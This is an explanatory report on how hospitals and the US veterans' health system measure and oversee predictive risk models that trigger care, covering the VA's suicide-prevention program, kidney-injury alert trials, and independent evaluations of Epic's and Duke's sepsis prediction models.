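# Overseeing predictive models that trigger care for high-risk patients: evidence from hospitals and veterans' health care

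## How a risk score becomes an intervention, and what can be measured

A clinical risk model is a formula that uses a patient's records to estimate the probability of a bad event within a stated time, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours or a suicide attempt in the next month. Most US hospitals now run predictive models inside their electronic health records. Some models only display a number for clinicians to read, while others trigger care. To trigger care, the hospital sets a threshold, which is a score or a rank, and every patient above it is flagged for an intervention. The intervention may be a pop-up alert prompting a doctor to check for sepsis, a call from a suicide-prevention team, or a review of the patient's opioid prescriptions. A program consists of the model and the staff, rules and care that follow a flag. Outcomes depend on the whole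 program, so a program can be bad even when its model is excellent.

Some of the best-studied programs belong to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest integrated health system in the country. According to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, the system provided care to more than 9 million veterans at 1,298 locations. Because the VA runs the clinics, keeps the records and employs the staff, it can score patients everywhere by the same formula and then trace what staff did for each one. It also has a pressing reason to do so, since the suicide rate in 2019 was 31.6 per 100,000 among veterans, compared with 16.8 among other US adults.

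### From the record to the outcome

A hypothetical 58-year-old veteran has depression and chronic pain, and attempted suicide last spring. REACH VET, the suicide-prevention program the VA has run nationally since 2017, can identify him only because he uses VA clinics. Its model scores veterans who have used VA care in the past two years. About three in five of the veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had received no VA care that year or the year before, so the model could have flagged few if any of them. The VA's records may also omit the hypothetical veteran's suicide attempt if a private hospital treated it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists missing fields and default placeholder values among the inputs that can make a model fail suddenly. An overseer can measure the share of the intended population that has a score and the share of records with gaps in the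 fields the model uses.

VA staff run the model once a month, combining 61 variables that include earlier suicide attempts and mental health diagnoses. The resulting probability can be wrong even if it is calculated correctly, because the formula comes from other patients at an earlier time. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model built in a hospital where 10% of patients get sepsis, which may underpredict risk in a hospital where 20% do. The population at a single site also changes over time, which gradually makes the estimates less accurate. Statisticians call this calibration drift. The basic check is to compare the number of events the model predicted with the number that occurred.

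The VA sets its threshold at the top 0.1% of patients by predicted risk at each medical facility, so larger facilities have longer lists. At seven facilities that GAO examined, the lists for June 2021 ran from 16 to 46 names. The same predicted probability could put a veteran on the list at one facility but not at another where more patients are at high risk. An overseer can count how many patients the threshold flags and, later, how many of those who attempted suicide were below it.

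If the veteran is listed, his name appears on an internal dashboard. A coordinator has a week to find a clinician for him and notify that clinician. The clinician then has another week to read the record for gaps in care, contact the veteran, tell him about his raised statistical risk and discuss what more the VA could offer. Counts of these steps are process measures. In December 2018, clinicians had evaluated the care of about 88% of listed veterans and attempted outreach to 86%. VA officials told GAO that both figures were 99% by June 2022. An unanswered call counts as attempted outreach, so the outreach figure does not show how many veterans were reached. After reading the record, the clinician may also decide that the veteran already has the care he needs. This is an override, which means a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or not to take the action it proposes.

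Even if the veteran comes in, the visit may not lead to an intervention. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, which sets out a test of a suicide-risk model in three large health systems, describes how this can happen in the usual workflow. Staff may miss the screening questionnaire, or the patient may refuse it or deny suicidal thoughts. Any of these can happen again at the fuller risk assessment. Health systems can count completed assessments, kept appointments and written safety plans.

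The last step is outcome monitoring, the regular measurement of what happened to patients, such as deaths, attempts or admissions. It is slow. In September 2022, GAO had national suicide figures only up to 2019. The results are also hard to interpret, because when care prevents a flagged patient's attempt, the data contain no event to confirm that the flag was right.

### Accuracy in a hospital of 1,000 patients

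"Accurate" has several meanings, and a model can be accurate in one sense but not in another. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 will have the event under ordinary care. The hospital's model flags 35 of those 50 patients and 95 others, for a total of 130.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flagged, here 35 of 50, or 70%. The model missed the other 15, so the false negative rate is 30%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 35 of 130, or 27%. Sensitivity matters most to the patient who is about to fall ill, while PPV reflects how often the nurse finds that a flag is false, here nearly three times in four.

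Both figures depend on where the hospital put its threshold, but discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients, does not. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who has the event scores higher than one who does not. With 50 patients who have the event and 950 who do not, the hospital has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If the patient with the event scores higher in about 41,300 of them, the AUC is 0.87. Random ranking would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

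Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a risk of 10% have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a programmer halved every probability in the hospital's model, the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, would not change, but the model would predict 25 events instead of 50. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, discuss two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease that other researchers had compared in 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the traditional cutoff of 20%, the well-calibrated formula would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

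Poor calibration causes a cutoff stated as a probability to flag too many or too few people, as with the British men, but it doesn't change who is selected by a cutoff stated as a rank. A clinician who reads the percentage beside a patient's name will still be misled about that patient's risk. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Estimate Risk* describes an opioid-risk model for the medical regulator in Alberta, Canada, and offers both kinds of cutoff. The model discriminated well but was poorly calibrated, so the rank cutoff is the safer choice.

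All these figures are also averages over everyone scored, so an overseer who looks only at them can miss a group for which the model performs poorly. In a 2021 study led by Yates Coley of Kaiser Permanente Washington, one suicide-risk model had a sensitivity of 41% for White patients, 7% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 3% for Black patients, according to the medical news outlet MDedge.

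### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

The PPV of 27% owes as much to the patients as to the model. The invented model flags 70% of those who have the event and 10% of those who do not (95 of 950). Keep both rates fixed and let the event become rarer. If 10 patients in 1,000 have it, the model catches 7 and wrongly flags 99, for a PPV of 6.6%. If only 1 in 1,000 has it, then among 10,000 patients the model catches 7 and wrongly flags 999, and the PPV is 0.7%. In general,

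PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) / (sensitivity × event rate + false alarm rate × (1 − event rate)),

where the false alarm rate is the share of patients without the event whom the model flags. As the event rate approaches zero the second term in the denominator swamps the first, and no change in the formula's quality need be involved.

Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports a separate model for each outcome. For visits to mental health specialists, the AUC was 0.851 for attempts and 0.861 for deaths, so the death model ranked patients slightly better. Yet of the patients with scores in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26%, or about one in 385, died by it.

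Whether a program with so low a PPV is worthwhile depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* estimates how accurate a model must be for the health care system to get good value from acting on it. For a program of active contact and follow-up, which is cheap, a PPV of 0.07% for suicide death was enough, or one death among about 1,400 flagged patients. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs much more, required a PPV of 0.2%. The fact that over 99% of flags are false is therefore of little use to an overseer who doesn't also know what is done for flagged patients, what it costs, and what burden it places on them.

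### Moving the threshold

A hospital that dislikes its number of missed cases can lower the threshold, and one whose staff complain about false alarms can raise it. Neither step improves the model. The invented hospital might face these choices:

| Threshold | Patients flagged | True cases flagged | False alarms | Cases missed | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 39 | 20 | 19 | 30 | 40% | 51% |
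| Middle | 130 | 35 | 95 | 15 | 70% | 27% |
| Low | 330 | 45 | 285 | 5 | 90% | 14% |

As the threshold is lowered, each additional case found comes with more false alarms. Moving from the high to the middle threshold finds 15 more cases and adds 76 false alarms, about 5 per additional case. Moving from the middle to the low threshold finds 10 more cases and adds 190 false alarms, or 19 per additional case.

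Whether 19 false alarms are worth one more case is a medical judgement, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and they show how to make it explicit. Acting on any risk of 10% or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. A measure called net benefit uses this ratio. It is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. With t at 10%, the weight is one ninth, and the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 17.9 for the high threshold, 24.4 for the middle and 13.3 for the low. If the intervention were a harmless phone call, and the hospital would accept 50 unnecessary calls to reach one patient in danger, the low threshold would have the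 highest net benefit.

Staffing often determines how high a patient's risk score must be to trigger an alert. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, advises hospitals to set the threshold according to their intensive care beds and staff as well as the model's sensitivity. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, on alerts for palliative care, starts from the share of patients for whom the hospital wants an alert and sets the risk threshold to match. This is sensible because an alert doesn't help if nobody has time to respond to it. But a threshold chosen this way leaves some patients who are in danger without an alert because there aren't enough staff, so whoever sets the staffing budget should be told how many cases were missed.

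Alert burden, the number of alerts staff receive, can also far exceed the number of flagged patients. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up that reappeared whenever a clinician opened the chart of a patient with a sudden loss of kidney function, unless that clinician had answered it in the past 48 hours. The trial's 6,030 patients generated 226,316 alerts, about 38 each, including silent alerts that the system logged for the comparison group but did not show to clinicians. The concern is alert fatigue, in which staff who receive many alerts, most of them false, pay less attention to all of them.

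### Accuracy, action and benefit

Three questions about a program are often treated as one: whether the model is accurate, whether staff act on it, and whether patients do better. Each needs its own evidence, and in some good trials the answers differ.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of displaying the results of the same model. In neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model that the team had already validated estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, and 596 visits with a risk of 2% or more entered the trial. Visits were randomly assigned to show the clinician either a pop-up alert or an icon in the side panel indicating an elevated risk score. Clinicians decided to screen for suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307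 with the icon (4%). The model's accuracy was the same in both groups, so measuring it could not have predicted this difference. The 42% overstates how much screening took place, because reviewers found a documented assessment for only 63 of the 121 visits. The trial could not measure whether patients benefited, because the records showed no suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thinking in either group within 30 days.

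Kidney alerts apply a fixed rule to a blood test to detect an existing injury, so there is little dispute about their accuracy. The remaining questions are whether staff act on the alerts and whether patients benefit. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent alerts with treatment advice to clinicians' phones at a hospital in Nanjing, China. In the alert group, 82.6% of patients received new intravenous fluids within two days, against 61.8% under usual care, and fewer received painkillers that can damage the kidneys. An overseer who tracked only these process measures would have judged the program a success, but kidney function a week later was no better, and deaths and dialysis were no less frequent.

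The Yale trial by Wilson and colleagues had more troubling results. Across six hospitals, the alert changed care slightly, and 21.3% of patients in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% in the comparison group. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. This finding is a warning more than a settled result, because it relies on a grouping of hospitals made after the fact and covers only 765 patients. The changes in care that the researchers measured also did not seem to account for the deaths. The researchers had noted a possible mechanism in advance: acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general remedy, so an alert may prompt treatment that a particular patient does not need. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues,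 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients, with somewhat more favorable results. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with lower mortality.

The share of events a program averts is the model's sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags staff act on and the share of treated patients in whom care prevents the event. In the invented hospital, the model at the middle threshold flags 35 of the 50 patients who would have the event without treatment. If staff act on 60% of those flags, they treat 21 patients, and if care prevents the event in a third of them, the program averts 7 events. If the hospital then lowers its threshold to raise sensitivity from 70% to 90%, the extra false alarms might tire staff until they act on only 40% of flags. The model would then flag 45 of the 50 patients, but staff would treat only 18 and the program would avert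 6 events, one fewer than before.

Override rates need the same care. Suppose staff at the middle threshold dismiss 79 of the 130 alerts, 65 for patients who would not have the event and 14 for patients who would. More than four in five of those dismissals are correct, even though an override rate of 61% may look like neglect. Staff who dismissed alerts at random could have the same override rate, but they would dismiss about 21 of the true cases. Only checking what happened to the patients whose alerts were dismissed can distinguish the two situations. Counting deaths or events won't settle the matter quickly either, because in a hospital that expects 50 events, chance alone moves the total by about 7 in either direction, which is as much as the whole program achieves.

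### The patients, and what an error costs them

The patients these models score are poorly placed to catch a mistake. A patient with sepsis may be confused or sedated. A suicidal person may hide their risk or avoid the clinic, and someone dependent on opioids needs the goodwill of the prescriber who receives the flag.

In every group, a patient the model fails to flag may get care late or never, and a clinician may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The harm from a wrong flag differs by group. A suicide alert can stigmatize a patient who was in no danger. A prescriber who responds to an opioid score by cutting the dose can leave a patient in pain and withdrawal. For the acutely ill, *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that nearly 70% of the neurological intensive care patients whom a mortality model classed as high risk survived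 to leave the hospital. The model's PPV was therefore slightly above the 27% in the invented hospital. That would be respectable for an alert that prompts a second look but far too low to justify limiting treatment, and the paper warns against that use.

Patients seldom know this is happening. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care and 46% were unsure, while 72% called it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI. Some hospitals have deliberately not told patients. When STAT, a health news outlet, investigated the practice in 2020, Justin Sanders, a palliative care physician in Boston, worried that patients would find out anyway and that the silence would undermine their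 trust.

Some trials have also gone ahead without patients' consent, sometimes for defensible reasons. At Vanderbilt, the ethics board waived consent because asking for it could have prompted the conversation about suicide that the trial was designed to measure. The boards overseeing the Yale trial waived it partly because they thought a kidney alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare, which the deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals later put in doubt. The VA's suicide-prevention program is more open, since clinicians have to tell flagged veterans about their raised risk. That duty covers only the 0.1% with the highest scores, so it excludes veterans whom the model scored too low.

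## The Epic sepsis model: wide use before independent testing

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection runs out of control and damages its organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work best when given early, but the first signs, such as fever, a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. No single test settles the diagnosis, and doctors are often sure only in retrospect. A model that could identify these patients a few hours sooner would be very useful.

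Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021, and it offers a sepsis model with the software. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the company built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of about 50 items from the record to a score from 0 to 100. At Michigan the software recalculated the score about every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays four days gets nearly 400 scores, and a single score above the threshold flags the patient. The model already had 170 customers running hundreds of hospitals by June 2021, when the first test that its authors called independent appeared.

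### What the model learned to predict

To fit such a formula, a developer needs a training label for each past patient, recording whether the patient had the event and when it began. Epic used the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who helped lead the 2021 test, objected to both choices. Billing habits differ between hospitals and between departments, and clinicians miss sepsis. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or billed counted as not having it, so fitting the model lowered the scores of similar patients.

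The model's inputs added to the problem. They included laboratory results, vital signs, earlier hospital visits and medication orders, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and an antibiotic. The score then jumps because past patients with such orders were often billed for sepsis. The alert is correct but gives the doctor no new information, a problem researchers call label leakage. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who later tested the model, put it more cautiously in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), saying her team suspected that some of the data encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

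A sign of this was public two years before the Michigan results. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) covered 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. One author worked for Epic. When sepsis was defined by billing codes, the model had an AUC of 0.73, and a threshold of 5 gave a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. The hospitals' existing early warning score did worse, with an AUC of 0.62 and a PPV of 33%. But the Epic score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, perhaps partly because the hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments. Even so, clinicians were already looking for sepsis in many patients when the flag came.

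### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's academic health system between December 2018 and October 2019. An external validation tests a model on patients whom the developer did not use to build it. The team replaced Epic's sepsis label with a stricter one. They counted a case as sepsis if it met the federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a billing code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

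By that definition, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. The PPV was 12%, so staff would evaluate about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis if they responded only to a patient's first alert. If they went back every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would make 109 evaluations per case.

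Many of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged did not need an alert. Only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose late treatment an alert might have sped up. Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. Clinicians were therefore late in treating roughly 870 sepsis patients, the group that stood to gain most from an alert. The model flagged 183 of them, or 21%, only slightly more than the 17% it flagged among patients who never had sepsis (6,128 of 35,903).

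Some of the gap between Colorado's PPV of 44% and Michigan's 12% comes from how common sepsis was at each site rather than from the model. Sepsis, as identified by billing codes, occurred in 18% of the Colorado hospitalizations. If that rate had been 7%, as in Michigan, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would have given Colorado a PPV of about 20%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from sensitivity, which was half as high in Michigan, while the false alarm rates were close (about 19% in Colorado and 17% in Michigan). One would expect sensitivity to fall when researchers stop crediting a model with cases that clinicians have already found.

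### Epic's defense

Epic disputed the findings. A representative told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*) that the analysis ignored the tuning that should come before use. The representative also said that a threshold of 6 was relatively low and suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, while a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The representative was right about this trade-off, but 6 is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the AUC. The scope for tuning was limited too, because the first version of the model had fixed weights.

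In the dispute over definitions, both sides were right about their own numbers. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two groups differed on what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Another hospital study, using billing codes as Epic had, found an AUC of 0.83. A hospital could thus reproduce the advertised accuracy by using Epic's definition, but that would confirm only that the model finds patients whom clinicians treat and bill for sepsis, while hospitals buy the alert to find patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss.

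Epic also pointed to results in patients, citing a South Carolina health system where use of the model was associated with lower sepsis mortality. Barey described a randomized study at MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Cleveland, in which emergency patients got antibiotics almost an hour sooner. These results do not contradict the Michigan ones, because MetroHealth paired the alert with a team of doctors and pharmacists, and a mediocre model can still do some good within a well-organized program. Barey also cited a 20.6% reduction in sepsis mortality reported by customers, but she gave no study design, so the figure is hard to weigh. Her comparison with SIRS, an older checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing and white cell count, deserves more attention. By Epic's analysis, the model found about 10% more patients with sepsis than SIRS did while flagging 27% fewer patients overall. A hospital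 that switched the model off because of the Michigan study might have gone back to a worse method.

### Accuracy before the clinician acts

The Michigan study counted scores up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The team took each patient's highest score before different cutoff times and measured how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without.

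| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than random ranking. The PPV of 5% in the last row equals the share of all patients who had sepsis, so at that stage a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than the average patient. The same model could look excellent or useless on the same patients, depending on which scores the evaluator included.

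The steep fall could mean that the model was copying the doctors, but it could also reflect the thinner records early in a stay, since any model does worse with less information. Kamran and colleagues recognized this difficulty and tried to adjust for it. The pattern across orders still points toward leakage. Counting only predictions made before the first order for fluids left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.61, while counting only those made before the first blood culture, a far more specific sign that someone suspects infection, lowered it to 0.53. Either way, the alert would give a nurse almost no useful warning before somebody else became suspicious. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic again responded that other organizations using different workflows had published good results for patients.

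Emergency departments were a fairer test of the model in one respect, because most sepsis there arrives from outside and clinicians have only just met the patient. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it on all 145,885 adult visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. At a threshold of 6, clinicians saw an alert in 7,183 visits. Of these patients, 2,253 had sepsis at some point in their hospital stay, giving a PPV of 31% and a sensitivity of 41%. Only 550 had sepsis within the six hours after an alert, the window Epic recommends, giving a PPV of 7.6%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for this window, but its denominator omits the 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert fell outside the six hours. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 10%.

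Timing was again the weak point. Half of the patients who had both sepsis and an alert got the alert after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. If anything, the Houston figures overstate the model's performance, because the study's definition of sepsis required a blood culture and antibiotics, and a live alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Harris Health, which runs the two hospitals, switched the model on in December 2022, eighteen months after the Michigan results appeared.

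### One formula at many hospitals

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals in one US network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These hospitals have the most to gain from an early warning. A likely reason for the worse performance is that when many patients are very sick, a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests are too common to distinguish those with an infection.

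Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the published validations of Epic's predictive tools. The first sepsis model had a combined AUC of 0.65, with a plausible range (0.61 to 0.70) entirely below the range Epic reported. Epic's figures were also too high for two other tools, which predict readmission and death, but its index of general deterioration had an AUC of 0.79, almost exactly as advertised.

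The pooled sepsis figure covers 922,754 encounters but comes from only three studies: the nine-hospital study and the two Michigan papers already described, which cover overlapping dates at the same hospital. In effect, the data come from two institutions. The review left out the Houston paper because it did not report an AUC, and the Colorado paper because it was a preprint. The variation between hospitals is more useful than the pooled figure. Based on that variation, Patel and colleagues advised hospitals to run any such model silently, with the scores hidden from clinicians, before using it.

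An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model can adapt to each site. That was fair, but by Epic's count, more than 100 organizations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### The second version

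Epic released the new model in November 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It also changes the label to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a measured worsening of organ function. Each hospital retrains the model on its own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

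Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To make the results comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| Health system | AUC | Score giving 60% sensitivity | PPV at that score | Sepsis cases excluded |
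|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old model ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. This is the best evidence that the new version is an improvement. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the better formula and how much from local training, because all four systems had retrained the new model and nobody could retrain the old one. A hospital that did not retrain the new model on its own data could not count on these results. It also could not copy a threshold from elsewhere, since the score threshold that caught 60% of cases at Emory was more than twice the one in Michigan.

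The last column of the table lists an exclusion that affects the sensitivity figure. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. Many of the excluded patients were probably ill enough on arrival for a doctor to notice, but hospitals should know that the 60% sensitivity figure does not include them.

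The alert burden remained high. Staff who responded to every score above the threshold would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours, or 4 to 8 if they counted sepsis at any later point in the stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts but could not make individual alerts more accurate.

The four-system study had the same weakness as the Houston one because it tested a live alert, which might prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by testing the new model before switching it on. Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts, trained it on about 250,000 encounters from 2023, then used it to score 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing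 clinicians the results. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, in line with the live studies and slightly above Epic's own range of 0.84 to 0.88. The alert's influence on clinicians is therefore unlikely to explain much of the new model's success.

The results still depended on the definition of sepsis. On the same scores, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for hospital quality and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance. At a threshold of 9, which balanced missed cases against false alarms for Sepsis-3, the model identified 82% of cases but flagged more than one encounter in five. Its PPV was 11%, or about nine flagged patients for each case found. The old model in Michigan flagged eight patients for each case found, but it identified only a third of the cases.

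The AUCs in these newer studies are also high partly because of which patients were included. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Ranking a patient with sepsis above one with a minor problem, such as a sprained ankle, is easy. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, where the decision is harder, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. The first Michigan test covered only hospitalized patients, so comparing its AUC of 0.63 with 0.89 exaggerates the progress. The side-by-side comparison at the four systems is a better guide to progress.

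The new version seems to have largely stopped relying on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by just one to three points, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. The Boston results were more mixed. Excluding scores that followed cultures or antibiotics made little difference, but excluding those that followed the first lactate order lowered the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75.

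The new label still has a version of the old fault, because under Sepsis-3 an infection counts as suspected only when a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so an untreated patient never becomes a case. The recorded onset may also come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centers read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The new model's median warning came 1.9 hours before that onset at Emory and 4.2 hours before it at MetroHealth. The comparison is biased against the model, because clinicians reading a written case in a sepsis survey are more alert than those on a busy ward. Still, it suggests that a warning a few hours before the official onset may not give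 an attentive doctor any advance notice.

### Sepsis Watch at a second health system

Duke University's health system instead built its own deep learning model, Sepsis Watch, for its emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of the original rollout, acknowledges that the evidence came from one center, that there were no data yet on clinical benefit, and that it was unknown how the model would perform elsewhere. It also warns that alerts lead to treatment of patients who never develop sepsis, which would complicate any later retraining.

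In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) then tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community system in Ohio with a different mix of patients. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, a spread of about 5 points, compared with 18 points for Epic's first model across nine hospitals.

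The contrast between Duke's model and Epic's should be discounted somewhat, because Duke's own researchers took part in the test, the data were several years old, and emergency departments see many healthy people, which produces high AUCs. The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV over all possible thresholds. It was between 0.18 and 0.25, close to the 0.24 for Epic's second version in Boston. Most of the Duke model's flags would therefore be false too. Duke did better than Epic in stating in print what it had not yet tested, then testing it and publishing the result.

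### What a buyer could have known

A hospital considering the first model in 2018 had more information than critics sometimes acknowledged. Epic said that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, along with accuracy figures and notes on training. Anyone who reviewed this material with a clinician could have noticed that the inputs included medication orders and asked how many correct alerts would come after the doctor had acted. The Colorado paper provided part of the answer in February 2019, when it reported a median alert time of seven hours after the first lactate test.

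Hospitals could not tell from Epic's documents how the model would perform on their own patients. Epic's figures showed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three health systems, but the AUC later ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within a single network. Customers also had little outside help in judging Epic's figures, because its performance reports were confidential and had not gone through scientific review. The problem extends beyond Epic's sepsis model. Stanford HAI's *Hospital AI Tools Aren't Well Documented* describes a study of the documents for widely used clinical models, which found that most of the documents contained little on fairness, long-term reliability or usefulness.

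A hospital could have estimated the model's sensitivity on its own patients quickly. Michigan had about 120 hospitalizations a day during the 2021 study, so running the model for eight days without showing clinicians the scores would have covered nearly 1,000 hospitalizations and about 66 cases of sepsis. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 33% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is enough to rule out the 66% seen in Colorado. Detecting smaller shortfalls, or differences between groups of patients, takes months. Deciding what counts as sepsis and when it began is harder, and a hospital that uses the vendor's definition in its test will tend to reproduce the vendor's results.

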